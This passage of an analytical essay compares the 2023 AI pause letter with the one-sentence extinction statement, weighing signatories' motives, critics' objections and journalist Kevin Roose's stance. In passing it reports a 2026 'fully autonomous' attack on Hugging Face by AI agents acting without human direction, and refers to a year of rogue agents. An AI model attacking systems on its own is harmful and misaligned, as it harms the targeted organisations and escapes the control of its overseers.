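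The essay does show that Roose takes the case for caution seriously. After the attack on Hugging Face, some employees left AI labs and warned of catastrophe. Newton and Roose promise to take such warnings seriously, because the people issuing them "have been right about a lot of things for a long time". Their second episode featured two safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired. Newton and Roose also distance themselves from accelerationists, who want the government to push AI forward as fast as possible, and suggest that some investors find regulation intolerable because it threatens their portfolios.

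None of this amounts to support for a pause. The hosts place themselves between the accelerationists and the sceptics, and they name Gary Marcus, who signed the pause letter, as a sceptic. Someone between those two camps could therefore support or oppose a pause. The hosts also say they don't agree on everything, so it is risky to read a joint essay as Roose's own opinion on a question it was not written to settle.

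According to WNYC, Roose and David Remnick used their November 2026 interview to look back on a year of rogue agents, fears of extinction and a backlash against data centres. A question about slowing AI development is likely given those subjects, but they don't indicate how Roose would answer it.

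## How the May 2023 extinction statement differed from the pause letter

On 30 May 2023, about two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence warning: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it, though none of them had signed the pause letter. In total, more than 350 researchers, executives and other professionals signed, according to Goudarzi (2023) in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Staff checked each signature by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). This guarded against false names like those that had embarrassed the Future of Life Institute in March.

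### Why the statement proposed no policy

Dan Hendrycks, the organisation's director, wanted to avoid a long statement because it could bury the main message and "people might object to small details", he told Meyer (2023) in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*. The Columbia Journalism Review quotes him as telling the New York Times that he had not wanted "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" because it would dilute the message. The signatories didn't necessarily agree on what the threat would look like or how to stop it. Hendrycks said he hoped the statement would lead other people to think about policy.

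He was avoiding a problem with the pause letter, which made a long list of demands and so gave anyone who disliked even one of them a reason not to sign.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* was also meant, according to its preamble, to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Researchers who worry about extinction may keep quiet if they expect colleagues to laugh, and their silence makes the worry look rare. A public list of names can end this without changing anybody's opinion of AI. HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter* reports that Hendrycks described the statement as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private.

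For this to work, the sentence had to be easy to sign, and it was, because it gives no probability or date. People who put the chance of extinction at 1% could sign it, as could people who thought extinction more likely than not. The organisation then claimed more than its signatories had when it headed the press release "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". Someone can think two dangers both deserve priority without thinking them equally large.

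### The two documents compared

| | Pause letter | Extinction statement |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm named** | Propaganda, lost jobs, replacement by machines, loss of control | Extinction |
| **Action requested** | At least six months without training models more powerful than GPT-4; a moratorium if labs would not agree | Priority for reducing the risk, by unspecified means |
| **Prominent signatories** | Bengio, Russell, Musk, Wozniak | Bengio, Russell, Hinton, the chief executives of the three leading labs |
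| **Cost to a leading lab** | A delay to its next large model | Nothing immediate |
| **Obvious weakness** | Hard to define, verify and enforce | Compatible with almost any policy |

Andrew Barto, Emad Mostaque, Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed both documents, as did Bengio and Russell. The May statement leaves out Barto's complaint about engineering standards, so a signature is not a reliable guide to someone's main fear.

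Geoffrey Hinton signed only the extinction statement, which let him state his fear without endorsing a pause he thought hopeless. He and Bengio still differ on this. In the Last Invention episode, Longview Investigations describes Bengio as pushing for regulation and even a moratorium on releasing new models, while Hinton thinks stopping is unrealistic and focuses on warning the public.

The signatories from Google DeepMind were also more senior. In March, the Future of Life Institute listed three of the company's research scientists among the prominent signatories. The Center for AI Safety's May list has the company's chief executive, chief operating officer and chief AGI scientist. Musk and Wozniak are not on it, although two co-founders of Musk's company xAI are. Wright (2023), in *Are AI luminaries too freaked out by their creation?*, judged the new signatories considerably more eminent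 and welcomed Musk's absence. Critics would now find it harder to dismiss the warning as one competitor's scheme, though they could still suspect the industry as a whole.

### Why a lab's chief executive could sign

Altman had complained that the pause letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Meyer observed that the 22-word extinction statement was hardly more nuanced, but that it dropped the call for a pause.

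Altman's position was more consistent than it sounds. A request to stop training at some limit needs to define the limit, which the Future of Life Institute had not done, while a statement that a danger deserves priority doesn't need that detail. A chief executive could also believe that AI might kill everyone and that stopping alone would only give a competitor the lead. If they doubted that others would comply with a pause, they would have had good reason to refuse the pause letter and sign the extinction statement.

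But a chief executive who felt no fear and only wanted to look responsible could have signed just as easily. Meyer suspected that the lack of detail was a large part of the appeal, since the sentence made the technology sound powerful and left the companies' options open. The signatures of Altman, Hassabis and Amodei are therefore weak evidence of what any of them would have given up to reduce the risk.

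The statement Altman signed committed him to so little that he could later become more wary of regulation without contradicting it. According to Longview Investigations, when he returned to the Senate in May 2025, two years after asking it for regulation, he said he still thought some policy was good but had become "more afraid that it could go too far".

Meta's leaders did not sign, however, as the Center for AI Safety pointed out in its press release. Meta also had AI to promote, so it would have had a reason to sign if talk of extinction were simply good advertising. *Is the AI doomsday narrative the product of a Big Tech conspiracy?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the broader point that most major technology executives play down or dismiss the risk of extinction. That counts against an industry-wide conspiracy, but the labs that did sign may still have expected to benefit.

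### The dispute over the statement

Supporters thought it mattered that people building the technology had publicly admitted the danger. Vincent reports in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* that Hendrycks told Australia's ABC the public "deserves to know what the stakes are". Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, responded by sharing the statement and writing that his government was looking at the matter very carefully. A few months earlier, the White House press secretary had laughed at the idea of extinction from AI, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9*.

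On the day the statement came out, a philosopher, an AI developer and a computer scientist criticized it in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023). Their first objection was that "risk of extinction from AI" was ambiguous but seemed to mean a machine acting on its own. They thought a malicious or reckless person using AI could do the same damage, and was likely to do it much sooner.

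Hendrycks did not restrict the danger to rogue machines. *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity* (Bova, 2023) reports that when CBS MoneyWatch asked him for details, he listed several routes to disaster, including the use of AI to create bioweapons. But journalists had to ask him what he meant, which rather supports the complaint about ambiguity. The critics' ordering of the dangers also looks less certain after the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which Obsolete calls "fully autonomous". The attack came nowhere near causing extinction, but the agents did not need a malicious person to direct them.

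Lazar and colleagues also argued that if the signatories thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything over to governments. If the signatories thought the danger was further off and would need a scientific advance nobody could foresee, the three critics argued, then harms already under way deserved more attention. The critics believed most signatories held the second view.

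The dilemma leaves out a third possibility, that the danger is some years away but the precautions will take just as long. Hendrycks took roughly this position in the press release, where he said that few people had pandemics in mind before COVID-19 and that it was not too early to build institutions for AI. His reply is sound on timing, because a government that waits until a danger is imminent may have no time to train inspectors or negotiate a treaty. But it doesn't establish how AI should rank against climate change or nuclear war, which the critics considered more pressing, and the statement contains no argument on that either.

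They were also suspicious of the leaders' motives. They thought the history of technology suggests that the greatest danger comes from people who use it to gain wealth and power, and the signatories who ran AI companies were in a good position to do that. Regulations designed around future rogue systems might strengthen those companies further. This is a reasonable fear about rules the companies help write, but a weaker objection to the statement, which proposes no rules. It also does not apply to the many signatories who were professors with no AI company to protect.

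Emily Bender again accused AI companies of shouting about a monster to draw attention away from practices such as data theft and heavy energy use, in a tweet quoted by the Columbia Journalism Review. Meyer had a milder version of the same worry. He feared extinction less than AI slowly damaging society as social media had, a kind of harm the statement does not mention.

Hendrycks answered that governments should deal with both, and named misinformation and malicious use among the immediate risks. His organisation, the Center for AI Safety, also supported several proposals from the AI ethics community, where much of the criticism originated. It said these included a demand by the AI Now Institute, a research group, that humans be able to override harmful automated decisions. This is decent evidence that the organisers were not trying to block action on present harms. It is a weaker answer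 to Bender, because far more people would read the one-sentence statement than the policy proposals published afterwards.

Meyer asked Bill McKibben, a signatory who has campaigned on climate change for decades, whether the statement might take attention away from that cause. McKibben replied that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped it might deal with one of these problems in time.

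### How Roose treated it

Roose covered the announcement for the Times in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023), and Hard Fork discussed the statement on 2 June. The headline attributes the warning to industry leaders, so it does not show that Roose agreed. Hendrycks's remarks to the paper, which other outlets repeated, explain his own thinking, not Roose's.

In his known interviews elsewhere, Roose does not compare the statement with the pause letter, say which he found more persuasive, or say whether he would have signed either. He comes nearest in the Last Invention episode, where he calls AI "truly uncharted territory". Someone who believes that might support a pause or only want AI risk treated as a general priority, as the extinction statement proposes.

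A later remark gives a little evidence of how Roose handles such warnings as a journalist. When he and Newton launched Machine Gods, they wrote that they had "always resisted being doomer journalists", as *Casey Newton and Kevin Roose Launch 'Machine Gods' AI Podcast With NPR* (2026) reports. They argued that coverage with room only for panic can leave people feeling hopeless. This joint statement came three years after the extinction statement and is about reporting, so someone could agree with it and still think the risk of extinction is quite serious.

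### Agreement on a danger or support for a remedy

Wright suggested that some signatories gave a stronger warning in May because the pause letter, which described more ordinary harms, had failed to produce much political action. Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning* noted that no moratorium had followed the letter. But Max Tegmark credited the letter with helping to bring about the Senate hearings, and politicians reacted to the extinction statement after two months of argument about the letter, so nobody can cleanly separate the effects of the two.

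The extinction statement is better evidence of what its signatories believed than the pause letter is, because it makes one claim, which anyone who signed presumably accepted. The Future of Life Institute conceded that not everyone who signed the pause letter agreed with it "a hundred percent", and some, like Moshe Vardi, agreed with very little of it.

The pause letter was more useful for finding out what companies would do because it asked for something they could refuse, and Sundar Pichai had to explain himself on Hard Fork. A chief executive could sign the extinction statement without explaining anything and continue training new models. John Mecklin, editor of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, told the Columbia Journalism Review that such warnings would be useful if they led governments to take the dangers seriously and begin drawing up rules. By that test, broad agreement is valuable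 mainly as a means to concrete action.

The AI workers' appeal of July 2026, whose signatories included co-founders of OpenAI and Anthropic, tried to combine the two approaches. It asked Washington to support work on tools for slowing AI, a request the government could grant or refuse. Yet Obsolete, whose author once made a "pause button" his main recommendation, later attributed the idea's appeal chiefly to how hard it was to object to. The extinction statement owed even more of its appeal to this.

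The chief executives could have offered more in 2023 without any of them having to pause alone. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed the one-sentence extinction statement. Each could also have promised to pause if the other two did, under terms that outsiders could check. They would still have had to settle those terms, deal with competition law and persuade companies such as Meta to join. But the promise would have required nothing of a lab until its rivals made it too, and a refusal to make it would have been informative.
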